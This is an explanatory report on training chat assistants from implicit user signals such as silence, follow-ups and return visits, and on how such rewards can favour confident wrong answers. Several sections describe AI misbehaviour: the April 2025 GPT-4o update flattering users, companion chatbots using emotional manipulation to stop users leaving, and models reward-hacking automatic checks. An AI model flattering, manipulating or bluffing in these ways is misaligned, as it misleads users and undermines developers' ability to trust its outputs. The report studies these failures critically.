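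Using the feedback gave the best scores on the short questions. On the longer ones, it gave lower scores than ignoring the feedback, and Vicuna scored lower than it had before training. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already precise, and that a model trained to guess at unstated wishes may follow precise instructions less closely.

Another test in the same paper supports this explanation. A reward model compared new answers written with the feedback to new answers written without it. It rated the answers that used the feedback higher only 19% of the time when it was given just the original request, but 48% of the time when it was also given the feedback. Much of the feedback evidently added requirements that weren't in the original request. For example, someone who asks for labels on a chart may have only just thought of them, and the first chart may have been correct.

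### Three ways to learn from a reply

#### Rewriting the failed answer

Jin and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite unsatisfactory answers using the user's next message, then trained the same model to prefer the rewrites to the originals. They also gave it a summary of each user's tastes, drawn from earlier conversations.

In a test on real requests, OpenAI's o3 model judged whether the trained model's answers would please a user more than ChatGPT's original ones. The trained model won 52.0% of the time, up from 32.5% before training. Rewriting answers without the user's feedback gave a win rate of 46.3%, so the feedback accounted for only about 6 of the 20 points gained.

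Much of the gain also depended on filtering. The researchers used a reward model to discard rewrites that scored lower than the original, along with other poor examples. Without this filtering, the gain on user-based tests was 2.5 points instead of 23.4. The researchers had also replaced ChatGPT's answers with new ones from Llama, so the complaints in the training data were about answers it no longer contained.

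In a separate experiment on correctness, Jin and colleagues took 10,000 wrong solutions to maths problems in which people had marked the faulty steps. Simulated users pointed out the error without correcting it, for example by saying that step 3 seemed to contain an error. Training on the solutions rewritten after this feedback raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. This is good evidence that a reply can improve accuracy even if it only points to the mistake. But the simulated users always knew where the mistake was, unlike a person who believes a wrong answer.

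The rewriting method needs a follow-up message. For requests without one, Jin and colleagues offer a second method, in which the model writes 64 new answers and a reward model picks the best and worst, taking the user's tastes into account. The user's silence counts neither for nor against the original answer. Whether the chosen answer is true then depends on the reward model.

#### Comparing probabilities with and without the reply

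Kleine Buening and colleagues use a method called self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own reaction to the user's reply. A language model writes one token at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. After the user replies, the method shows the model that reply as if it had known it in advance, and recalculates the probability of every token in the original answer. The learning signal for token *y*ᵢ is

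*A*ᵢ = log [ *P*(*y*ᵢ | *x*, *o*, *y*₍<ᵢ₎) / *P*(*y*ᵢ | *x*, *y*₍<ᵢ₎) ],

where *x* is the conversation up to the answer, *o* is the user's reply, and *y*₍<ᵢ₎ stands for the tokens already written. If the reply makes a token more likely, *A*ᵢ is positive and training reinforces the token. If it makes the token less likely, training discourages it.

In the researchers' example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The assistant writes "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that she had asked for YES or NO only. With invented probabilities, the calculation might look like this:

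| Token | Probability without the reply | Probability with the reply | *A*ᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.70 | 0.75 | +0.07 |
| , (comma) | 0.60 | 0.05 | −2.48 |
| water | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.51 |

Training would barely change the YES but strongly discourage the comma, so the model would learn to stop after one word. This is much more precise than giving the whole answer a bad score, but it doesn't check whether YES is correct. If a user replied "just give me a straight answer", the same method would probably discourage a justified warning that the answer might be wrong.

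The gains were mostly modest. Training on conversations selected for their feedback raised the score of Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval, a test of how well a model follows instructions. The smaller Qwen3-4B improved from 37.9% to 46.1%, but its score on difficult maths and coding questions fell from 9.0% to 7.8%. Training on randomly chosen WildChat conversations raised Qwen3-8B's AlpacaEval score only to 50.7% and lowered its maths and coding score from 14.0% to 13.4%.

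Kleine Buening and colleagues dropped about 6,000 of the 20,000 selected conversations because they had no follow-up. The model also learns nothing from the last answer in any conversation, because no user message follows it. Unrelated replies from users have little effect. In one example, a user asks for an email and then for the product of 27 and 4, and the signal for every token in the email is close to zero. The researchers occasionally saw positive values after a change of subject, but they were far too weak to count as full approval.

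#### Scores and hints

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains an AI agent while people use it. A judge model reads each answer and whatever came next, and extracts up to two signals. The evaluative signal is a score of +1, 0 or −1. The directive signal is a short hint about how to improve, which the judge writes only if the reply contains a usable correction, such as "you should have checked the file first". The system then compares token probabilities with and without the hint, much as Kleine Buening and colleagues do with the whole reply.

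The researchers tested the system with simulated users who had different preferences. A student wanted homework answers that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. They counted the sessions it took for the agent to meet the preference in its first response three times in a row. This took an average of 10.3 sessions with both signals, 14.1 with scores alone and 29.7 with hints alone.

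All three preferences concern style, and the test used simple features such as bold text, length and warm phrases to measure whether the agent had met them. In one example, the agent's comment on a student's work went from "Correct answer: 189 hours" to several lines of praise, including "Brilliant work!" A few replies can evidently change an assistant's tone, but the test didn't check whether the agent's comments became more accurate.

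The scoring rule has part of the same problem as silence. Under its instructions, the judge gives +1 if the user moves on or says thanks, −1 if the user asks for a change, and 0 if the next message is ambiguous. A false answer therefore gets +1 if the user believes it and starts the next task. An answer with no next message gets no score.

For agents that operate software, however, the next event can be a program's output instead of a user message. If the traveller had asked an agent to cancel her ticket and the airline's system had rejected the refund, the rejection would have revealed the error whether or not she noticed it.

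### When moving on is good evidence

Treating a user's move to the next task as approval can work well if users can see every mistake. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024), Chen, Gul and colleagues had people describe abstract shapes to a model, which had to pick the right three to five out of ten. The original version of the model later read the conversations and labelled each choice as good or bad based on what the person said next. It was instructed to count moving on to the next stage as positive.

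After six rounds of use and retraining, the best-performing version completed 82% of games successfully, up from 31%. The researchers redeployed the original model at the end and it completed only 33%, so the improvement wasn't due to people learning to play better. The model's labels were also fairly reliable, as people had been dissatisfied with less than 10% of the choices it labelled as good.

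The players knew which shapes were right and could see what the model had selected, so they had little reason to move on after an error. Chen and colleagues left out the last action in every game, so this system would have learned nothing from the traveller's conversation.

### Errors that nobody mentions

Methods that depend on replies learn only from people who write back. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues processed the million LMSYS conversations, they first dropped about two thirds because the user had sent only one message. Users who keep talking also let many errors pass. In 100 conversations with a chatbot from 2019, annotators marked 48 errors, but the users gave feedback only 11 times, so at least 37 errors probably drew no feedback.

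The errors that users mention are unlikely to be a representative sample. With the invented rates from the fare example, users would mention 30 of every 100 confident errors and 60 of every 100 hedged ones. The assistant would therefore be corrected more often when it had already warned the user that it might be wrong than when it had sounded sure.

The sample also leaves out people who seldom complain, because Jin and colleagues kept only users with enough conversation history and meaningful feedback. That filter makes sense for learning personal tastes.

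#### Why leaving out silence isn't neutral

Dropping silent conversations doesn't fully avoid rewarding silence if the developer scores complaints as −1 and uses those scores directly in reinforcement learning, as OpenClaw-RL does. A dropped conversation has the same effect on training as one scored 0. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change, on average, which answers the training favours, so scoring complaints −1 and silence 0 favours the same answers as scoring complaints 0 and silence 1.

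The advantage of reading the reply is that harmless questions no longer have to count against the assistant. In the fare example, 100 confident answers led to follow-ups on 12 wrong answers and 6 right ones, while 100 hedged answers led to 24 and 18. The average scores under three rules would be:

| Rule | Confident | Hedged | Advantage of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence 1, any follow-up 0 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
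| Follow-up on a wrong answer −1, everything else 0 | −0.12 | −0.24 | 0.12 |
| Any follow-up −1, silence 0 | −0.18 | −0.42 | 0.24 |

Reading the user's next message halves the advantage of confident answers if the judge can tell real complaints from harmless questions. Some advantage remains because users catch fewer of the confident errors. If the judge treats every "Are you sure?" as a complaint, the full advantage returns. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' instructions to their labelling model give this question as an example of a response to an error, but users may also reasonably ask it after an honest warning.

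A correction is more useful than a complaint because it can help people who never write. Another passenger with the same type of ticket might reply that the fare is non-refundable, and a model trained on his correction could then give the traveller the right answer. Alexa similarly used some customers' rephrased requests to fix errors for everyone. But the passenger might be wrong or deliberately misleading. Kleine Buening et al. and Wang et al. both warn that harmful feedback can steer this kind of training, so the airline would need to check his correction against its fare rules before using it.

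## Does it help to reward users' return instead?

Rewarding return can help with errors that users discover later, which a reward for silence misses. A return signal records whether someone comes back to the product after a day, a week or longer. The wrong answer the traveller received looked like a success when she closed the window, but four days later she found out at the counter that she couldn't refund her ticket. If she then stopped using the assistant, a developer who waited a month before labelling the conversation could count it as a failure without knowing anything about fares.

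For this to work, the user has to find out about the error, blame the assistant for it and behave differently. The traveller did find out, but she might blame the airline's rules or assume she had misread the answer. Even if she blamed the assistant, she might have to keep using the airline because no other flies her route. She might also go straight back to the assistant to complain, which a simple return signal would reward.

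### When a wrong answer keeps people away

Suppose that 60% of users return within a month after a right answer and 57% after "I don't know". After a wrong answer, the share is

0.60 × (1 − *d* × *b* × *s*),

where *d* is the share who discover the error in time, *b* is the share of those who blame the assistant, and *s* is the share of those who stay away because of it. The values below are invented. As before, the threshold is the chance of being right above which guessing earns more than abstaining.

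| Question | *d* | *b* | *s* | Return after a wrong answer | Threshold for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is my ticket refundable? | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 38.4% | 0.86 |
| When was this castle built? | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 59.1% | Below 0, so guessing always pays |

The same reward would make the assistant very cautious about refunds and teach it to bluff about castles. A wrong date for a castle seldom matters, but some serious errors are just as hard to discover. For example, someone who takes a useless remedy for an illness that clears up on its own will probably thank the assistant and come back.

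The effect on return can also be too small to measure. For example, two versions of an assistant might each answer one question per user, with one wrong 10% of the time and the other 5%. If the questions are about refunds, the better version raises the return rate by about 1.1 percentage points, and an A/B test would need roughly 33,000 users per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the questions are about castles, the gain is 0.045 points and the test would need about 19 million users per version.

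Crediting or blaming a single answer is even harder. Someone who gets 40 answers in a month and then leaves may have left because of one of them, or because she changed jobs. If the developer labels all 40 as bad, the correct answers are penalised too. Averaging over many users helps only if the bad answers have something in common that the reward model can detect. An A/B test avoids much of this problem because it compares whole versions across randomly assigned users, but it doesn't remove the delay. At Cursor's pace of one release every five hours, a label that takes 30 days could arrive 144 versions late.

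### The bug that raised Bing's revenue

A well-known Bing experiment shows why a company might prefer to measure whether users return rather than how active they are within a visit. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes how a bug in the experiment gave some users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user by more than 30%. Bing's executives had set query share and revenue per search as long-term goals, so the bug looked like a success by those standards.

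People were searching more because they couldn't find what they wanted. They also clicked on more ads, which had become more useful compared with the bad results. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices, earns more for a while and then loses its customers to competitors. They offer this as an explanation and don't report that people exposed to the bug came back less often.

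To find a better measure, the team split the number of queries in a month into three factors:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session.

The number of users is not useful in an A/B test, because the experimenters decide how many people see each version. Queries per session should generally fall, since a good search engine lets people finish quickly. Sessions per user should rise, assuming satisfied people come back more often, so the team made this a key part of how it judged experiments.

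Suppose someone has 8 sessions a month with 2 queries each, or 16 queries. If poor results from the bug push her to 2.2 queries per session, she makes 17.6 queries, which looks like a 10% improvement. If she later gets frustrated and drops to 7 sessions, she makes 15.4, fewer than she started with. Sessions per user would show the decline, but only after she had started coming back less often.

Kohavi and colleagues want fewer queries per session only if the user completes the task, because a fall can also mean that people are giving up. Rewarding silence alone lacks this condition, which Microsoft's later Session Success Rate attempts to measure. Without it, a developer could make Bing's mistake in reverse and treat a drop in follow-ups as an improvement when users had given up or believed a false answer.

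The case for sessions per user depends on a better experience bringing people back. Kohavi and colleagues note that an experiment can't measure whether a better experience also attracts more users overall. They also found that, for several of Bing's key metrics, running an experiment for longer didn't make the estimated percentage change more precise.

### Signals that predict return

Because it takes so long to observe whether users return, companies that recommend videos or posts look for quicker signals that predict it. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), which draws on a workshop, reports that YouTube switched in 2012 from maximising clicks to a mixture of clicks and watch time. Clicks fell at first, but retention rose in the long run. Clicks show only that a title was tempting, so adding watch time gave some idea of whether the video lived up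 to it.

Workshop participants generally found that signals involving more time, effort or intention predicted retention better. A long comment was a better predictor than a short one, and saving a post was a better predictor than seeing it. These are practitioners' generalisations, and they don't apply neatly to chat, where the user who writes the longest message may be explaining what the assistant got wrong. They also give no reason to expect silence to predict retention well, since it takes no effort.

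Chatbot developers have had mixed results with quick signals. Chai brought more new users back by rewarding messages that users didn't ask to replace. Meta rewarded heart reactions, which were also associated with return, but this taught its chatbot to say goodbye. A signal that predicts return in existing conversations can stop predicting it once a model has been trained to produce that signal.

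### What people do and what they want

Rewarding return is also attractive because people may choose more carefully whether to open an app than whether to keep using it. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that clicks and similar signals mostly reflect fast, emotional reactions. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare this to a party guest who absent-mindedly empties a bowl of crisps. A host who refills the bowl for that reason may not be helping her.

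In their model, each user has an impulsive side, system 1, and a considered side, system 2. System 2 decides whether to visit. Once the user is there, each item triggers system 1 with probability *p*, and she then moves on to the next item without thinking about it. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to leave. While she is still interested, the average item is worth *v* to system 2, and she remains interested after each item with probability *q*. For each item, she gives up *W*, the value of what she could have done with that time instead.

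If she visits, her average net benefit *S* and the average number of items she views *T* are

*S* = (*v* − *W*) / (1 − *q*) − *pW* / (1 − *p*),

*T* = 1 / (1 − *q*) + *p* / (1 − *p*).

In each formula, the first term covers the time when she is getting something out of the visit, and the second covers the time when only impulse keeps her there. With *v* = 2, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.8, the formulas give:

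| Chance that an item hooks her (*p*) | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 (she stops visiting) |

A platform that maximises time spent would therefore raise *p* until the visit was worth nothing to her, and time spent would rise steadily along the way. If it raised *p* any further, she would quit "cold turkey". The platform can't detect the problem from session length, because better content also makes sessions longer. Kleinberg and colleagues assume throughout that the platform wants to make its users happy, so the failure doesn't depend on the platform being greedy.

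The platform can use the number of people who visit to tell the difference. In one example, Kleinberg and colleagues let users differ in how good their alternatives are. Under the formulas, as *p* rises from 0 to 0.7, the average visit grows from 2 items to 4.3, while the share of people who visit at all falls from 100% to about 38%. Long visits by a shrinking group suggest that the content is compulsive.

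The model also provides a test that doesn't require waiting for people to quit. If a platform suggests a break and many users leave immediately, system 1 was probably keeping them there. OpenAI added break reminders to long ChatGPT sessions in August 2025 to keep users in control of their time. How people respond to them could be informative, although someone who declines a break may be busy or hooked.

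For assistants, the weak point of rewarding return is that system 2 has to estimate accurately how much good the platform does. A person who believes false answers will overestimate it. Suppose that nothing hooks her (*p* = 0) and she thinks each answer is worth 2, but errors reduce its real value to 0.8. She keeps coming back because she expects a net benefit of 5 per visit, but she actually loses 1. She decides to return after careful thought, but she can't correct for errors she doesn't know about.

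The model also leaves out habits. Kleinberg and colleagues point to evidence that people adapt to what they consume, and that this may contribute a lot to overuse. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) models a different change over time, in which people visit more often while the recommendations are useful enough but lose interest with heavy use. A platform that encourages as much use as possible today may therefore get fewer visits later.

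### Inferring usefulness from return times

In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) use the timing of visits to try to infer why people return. They accept that return can also be impulsive, as when someone picks up her phone without a purpose. They propose that an entertaining but empty visit draws people back only briefly, while a useful one has a lasting effect.

They model visits with a Hawkes process, in which each event temporarily makes further events more likely. Seismologists use similar models for aftershocks. The expected rate of visits at time *t* is

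*λ*(*t*) = *μ* + Σ [*α*₁*β*₁e^(−*β*₁(*t* − *t*′)) + *α*₂*β*₂e^(−*β*₂(*t* − *t*′))],

where *μ* is the user's basic rate and the sum runs over her past visits, each at a time *t*′. For each visit, *α*₁ is the expected number of extra visits triggered by impulse and *α*₂ the number triggered by usefulness. The values *β*₁ and *β*₂ set how quickly each effect fades, with *β*₁ larger.

Suppose one visit triggers, on average, half an extra impulsive visit and half an extra useful one, with *β*₁ at 2 per day for impulse and *β*₂ at 0.1 per day for usefulness. About 98% of the impulsive returns then happen within two days, compared with 18% of the useful ones. A week later, usefulness still adds 0.025 visits per day, while impulse adds almost nothing. A developer who checks for return the next day would therefore mostly measure impulse, and waiting longer gives a better signal of usefulness.

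Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, enough data on past visits can separate the two effects. In their experiments, recommending content by estimated usefulness served users much better than recommending by engagement. But the data were synthetic, so the experiments show only that the method works when people behave as the model assumes. They also exclude long-term addiction, in which people may keep coming back whatever their experience was like.

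The assumption about timing causes a particular problem for false answers. A user who never discovers the error may feel the benefit for months, so the model would classify the answer as useful. If she does discover it, the pull may last for weeks and then vanish that day, which fits neither of the two fading curves.

The method doesn't solve the problem of credit either. It represents each visit by the average of the items the user interacted with, so one disastrous answer among ten good ones would hardly change the average. It can still learn which features, such as a video's topic or style, tend to come before lasting returns, if those features are known in advance. But "Your fare is refundable" and "Your fare is non-refundable" have nearly the same features, and which one is true depends on the ticket.

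### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, is the best-documented case in which users' return seems to have favoured the wrong version of an assistant. The update, completed on 25 April 2025, made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began rolling it back three days later.

OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes to memory and fresher data. It believes part of the cause was that these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The model did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in an A/B test that covered ratings, side-by-side preferences and "usage patterns". Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users.

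Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the *New York Times* article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Four of them said that people in the A/B test preferred answers from one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to validate users and keep the conversation going, but OpenAI released it anyway. Employees who later looked for the cause concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

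*Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, a *Wall Street Journal* article by Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT displayed millions of times a day. Early versions trained heavily on these choices improved little in internal tests of science and reasoning. Engineers kept using the choices as a training signal in later updates because the model was popular, although some staff warned that relying on them too much could make it unsafe.

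Together, these accounts establish different things about each signal:

| Signal | Part of training? | Part of the choice between versions? |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up and thumbs-down | Yes, according to OpenAI | Yes, according to OpenAI |
| Side-by-side preferences | Yes, according to the *Journal* article | Yes, according to OpenAI |
| Daily return | Not documented | Yes, according to employees interviewed by Hill and Valentino-DeVries |

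So in this episode, a company picked a version of its assistant partly because users returned to it, rather than training the assistant on return. Choosing among a few finished versions optimizes for return much less strongly than training on thousands of scored answers, but it was enough to let a flattering version through.

The problem came to light through user complaints rather than the metrics. Vocal users began to complain as soon as OpenAI released HH, and the company withdrew it before anyone could see whether people would have tired of it after a month. The return signal may have failed partly because the test was too short, but flattered users also have no moment of discovery like the traveller's at the counter. Someone told that her business plan is brilliant may not learn otherwise for years, if ever.

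Rewarding return also differs from rewarding silence. The tone team complained that HH encouraged people to keep talking, which a reward for silence would discourage. Rewarding return may therefore replace some of the pressure to close conversations with pressure to be pleasant to talk to, and neither pressure depends directly on whether the answers are true.

#### OpenAI's later statements

OpenAI said in its first response, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. It didn't say how it would measure this. If the employees' account is right, a somewhat longer-term signal was already available in April and favoured the same version as the ratings did.

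OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it had changed how it uses feedback and was improving how it measures long-term usefulness, not just whether people liked an answer in the moment. It also described users' return as a sign that ChatGPT is useful, and said that people whom ChatGPT really helps will want to subscribe long term. A spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that November, too, that return is a sign of usefulness.

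Rewarding users' return can conflict with making an assistant safer. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less validating than GPT-4o and pushed back against delusional thinking, but some users found it cold. In October, according to four employees, ChatGPT's head, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. In December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for "better use of user signals" in a "code red" memo, as quoted in Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*.

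OpenAI's later statement, *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, reports record numbers of daily and weekly users and says that advertising must be clearly labelled and useful. OpenAI does not say in any of these statements that it trains its models on whether users return. But the statements show that it has commercial reasons to care whether they do, regardless of what return reveals about usefulness.

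Some people also keep returning to a model long after its faults become public. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, 0.1% of ChatGPT users were still choosing it every day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at about 100,000 people. Many protested. They may have valued its warmth for good reasons, and almost everyone else had moved on, so this is weak evidence about the average user. But return rates are a poor way to detect harm to the people most attached to a product. In a month-long study of 981 ChatGPT users by OpenAI and MIT, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries also describe, those with the worst mental and social outcomes were on average those who used it most. The study doesn't show whether heavy use harmed them or unhappy people used it more.

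### How companion apps respond to goodbyes

Apps that offer AI friends or partners show what a reward for staying could look like. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six of these apps responded when a user said goodbye. In each of 200 conversations per app, a language model played the user for four exchanges, and the researchers then sent a farewell from a prepared list. Two people classified each reply.

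In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies used emotional manipulation to keep the user from leaving. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing and belongs to a public benefit corporation, never used emotional manipulation.

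The researchers then tested such replies on 1,161 people. Each chatted for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4, said goodbye, received one of six replies and could then leave or keep chatting. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a single exchange from a fictional app and said how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit (0 to 100) |
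|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| The user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| The chatbot needs the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| The user owes the chatbot an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| The chatbot grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| The chatbot has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |

All five tactics kept people longer than a neutral reply. The most effective one, a hint that the chatbot had something more to say, produced more than 14 times as many messages. It worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, so its effect didn't depend on a long relationship.

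People stayed for reasons other than enjoyment. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint, and anger explained part of the extra writing in response to the other tactics. De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In 75.4% of them, the user said again that she wanted to leave, and in 42.8% she was being polite. A developer who rewarded replies would have counted these repeated goodbyes as successes.

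The last column of the table shows that the intention to quit rose sharply when the chatbot was needy, demanding or coercive, so a reward for return might well discourage those tactics. It didn't rise significantly for the hint or for the suggestion that the user was leaving too soon. Rewarding return could therefore teach a chatbot to avoid clumsy manipulation and keep the kind that people don't resent. However, people stated these intentions after reading one exchange, and nobody tracked whether users of a real app came back.

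De Freitas and colleagues observed what the apps did but didn't establish why. The companies have a motive to keep people talking because they earn more when people stay, and the contrast with Flourish fits that explanation. But a clingy reply could also come from the personality written for a character, from instructions to the model, or from romantic fiction in its training data. Chai's results count against a simple link to training. Its developers had tested a reward for continuing the conversation, yet Chai had the lowest rate of manipulation among the five apps that manipulated users.

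## How can these signals be used without rewarding premature closure?

A developer can start by not counting silence as approval. When a conversation ends without a follow-up, the log records what the assistant wrote and when the user left, but not what the user thought of the answer. Deleting such conversations doesn't solve the problem, because a system that penalises complaints will still favour answers that nobody complains about. The developer has to estimate what the silent users thought, then separately check whether the answers were right.

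### Silence as a missing label

Statisticians call data "missing not at random" when the chance of seeing a value depends on the value itself. *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of film ratings. People mostly watch and rate films they like, so low ratings are scarce. A developer who tests predictions only against the available ratings may therefore prefer bad predictions to good ones.

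The usual correction is inverse propensity weighting, which divides each observed judgement by the chance that such a user would have given one (the propensity):

estimated average = (1/*N*) × Σ *y*ᵢ / *P*ᵢ.

Here *N* is the number of answers, rated or not, and the sum runs over the rated ones. For each of those, *y*ᵢ is the judgement (1 for good, 0 for bad) and *P*ᵢ is the propensity. Suppose that unhappy users are ten times as likely to leave a rating as happy ones:

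| | Users | Chance of a rating | Ratings | Users each rating stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 700 | 2% | 14 | 50 |
| Dissatisfied | 300 | 20% | 60 | 5 |

The raw ratings suggest that 19% of users are satisfied (14 of 74). The weighted ones give the correct figure of 70%.

Schnabel and colleagues checked the method against people's ratings of randomly chosen items. It reduced the mean squared error of predicted ratings from 1.89 to 0.99 for songs on Yahoo, and from 1.20 to 1.09 for coats in a mock online shop. They needed a small random sample of about 2,700 ratings to estimate the propensities for Yahoo. For the coats they used facts about the shopper and the coat, which works only if those facts explain who rates what. In chat, whether a user complains about a wrong answer depends largely on whether she noticed the mistake, which the log doesn't record.

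The method is unreliable when the propensity is close to zero. Suppose 300 users believe a false answer and each has a 0.1% chance of reporting it. About three times in four, nobody reports it and the method estimates zero errors for the group. If one person does report it, the method counts her report as 1,000 users, more than three times the size of the group. The estimate is correct on average but useless in any single case. Schnabel and colleagues note that overestimating small propensities can make results steadier, but here that would undercount the users who were misled. The method also can't account for someone like the traveller, who had no chance of reporting the error on the day and so left no judgement to weight.

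Weighting also does little good if the developer still counts missing feedback as a dislike. Wang and colleagues simulated implicit feedback on three sets of rated answers and measured how much of the variation in the original ratings each method could explain. On one set, in which an AI model had supplied the ratings, counting every missing reaction as a dislike explained 15%, with or without propensity weights. Their own method, which estimates how likely each unmarked answer is to have pleased the user, explained 52%. Its advantage was largest when few satisfied users reacted, as is normal in chat. But the method estimates whether users approved of an answer, not whether the answer was accurate.

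### Auditing a random sample

Someone therefore has to check the answers. In an audit, the developer draws conversations at random from the whole log, and reviewers compare each answer with an outside source, such as the airline's fare rules. The developer sets each conversation's chance of being sampled, so these propensities are known and never zero.

Take an invented case in which users are silent after 82% of confident answers and 58% of hedged ones, while both kinds are right 60% of the time. The developer doesn't know the 60% and audits 200 answers of each kind. The margin of error for the difference in accuracy, at 95% confidence, is

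1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 200) ≈ 0.096,

or about 10 percentage points. If the two samples come out roughly equal, the developer can conclude that the 24-point gap in silence is not a gap in accuracy.

The sample has to cover every kind of ending. With the follow-up rates from the fare example, auditing only part of the log would give a false picture:

| Conversations audited | Confident answers that were right | Hedged answers that were right |
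|---|---|---|
| All | 60% | 60% |
| Silent endings only | 66% | 72% |
| Follow-ups only | 33% | 43% |

Hedged answers look more accurate in both parts of the log, even though the two styles are equally accurate overall. This happens because answers followed by silence are more accurate in both styles, and confident answers are more often followed by silence.

A developer can also use an audit to correct the reward. If the log contains equal numbers of answers in each style, 69% of answers without a follow-up are right, compared with 40% of those with one. Scoring silence 0.69 and a follow-up 0.40, instead of 1 and 0, cuts the advantage of confident answers from 0.24 to 0.07. If the developer calculates these scores separately for each style, both styles average 0.60 and the advantage disappears. Training may then favor another style that the audit didn't distinguish, so the developer has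 to repeat the audit as the model changes.

Measuring the difference to within 5 points takes about 740 answers of each kind, and measuring it to within 2 points takes about 4,600. At ten minutes an answer, a reviewer would need 67 hours for even the original 400. Hwang and colleagues made better use of their judges by sampling difficult sessions more often, and they note that estimates for all traffic must then weight each session by the inverse of its chance of being sampled. An airline could likewise sample refund questions more often, since errors there cost the most.

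Reviewers who judge whether an answer sounds right will make the same mistake as the traveller. The audit must also stay separate from training. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, a 2026 paper on reward hacking, warns that true quality may begin to fall while the measured reward is still rising, so deciding when to stop training requires evidence that was not used in training. Once a developer has used audited answers to train a reward model, they need new audited answers to judge the result.

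### Waiting for outcomes that expose errors

Audits cover hundreds of answers, while a popular assistant gives millions. Some products produce further evidence by themselves, if the developer waits for it and connects it to the conversation:

| Outcome | What it can expose | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The code passes its tests | A program that doesn't work | The tests miss the bug |
| An edit is still in the code a week later | A change that the programmer had to undo | Nobody has looked at that file since |
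| The customer makes contact again within days | Advice that failed in practice | She has a new question, or a misled customer hasn't found out yet |
| The user answers a question sent later | An error that only appears in use | Few people reply |

For the traveller, timing and wording matter more than the number of replies. The day after her conversation, she would have said she was satisfied. Asking her "Did you get your refund?" a week later would have exposed the error. If she doesn't answer, the label is again missing, but weighting works better at this stage because people who have discovered an error have a reason to reply. The airline could also look up the refund without asking her, but connecting its booking records to its chat logs takes engineering work and raises privacy concerns.

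Waiting for feedback slows training, although the delay may matter less for longer tasks. Jackson and colleagues say that Composer's users now typically react within an hour of a suggested edit. They expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as coding agents start to work alone for hours, because users will then judge a complete result.

Models can game automatic checks too. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) reports that models trained to satisfy requirements a program can check gave answers that were worse in other ways. Pulling the model back towards its original behaviour restored quality, but left the score on the checked requirements at 23.0, barely above the original 22.2. A redesigned reward raised that score to 28.8 without reducing quality. An airline that rewarded an assistant for citing a fare rule would similarly need to check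 that the rule applied to the ticket.

### Making accuracy a condition

Better evidence still has to be combined with the other rewards. After Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye, Han and colleagues suggested rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score was high, instead of adding the two scores. They expected this to prevent repeated goodbyes while still allowing a farewell when the user wanted one, but left testing it to future work. For factual questions, the reward would have to depend on accuracy instead, because a wrong answer can look helpful.

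To compare adding rewards with setting a condition, suppose that a right answer earns 1, the user's silence earns another 0.5, and users follow up on 10% of right answers, 30% of wrong ones and 70% of abstentions.

| Rule | Right answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" | Guessing pays if the chance of being right is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
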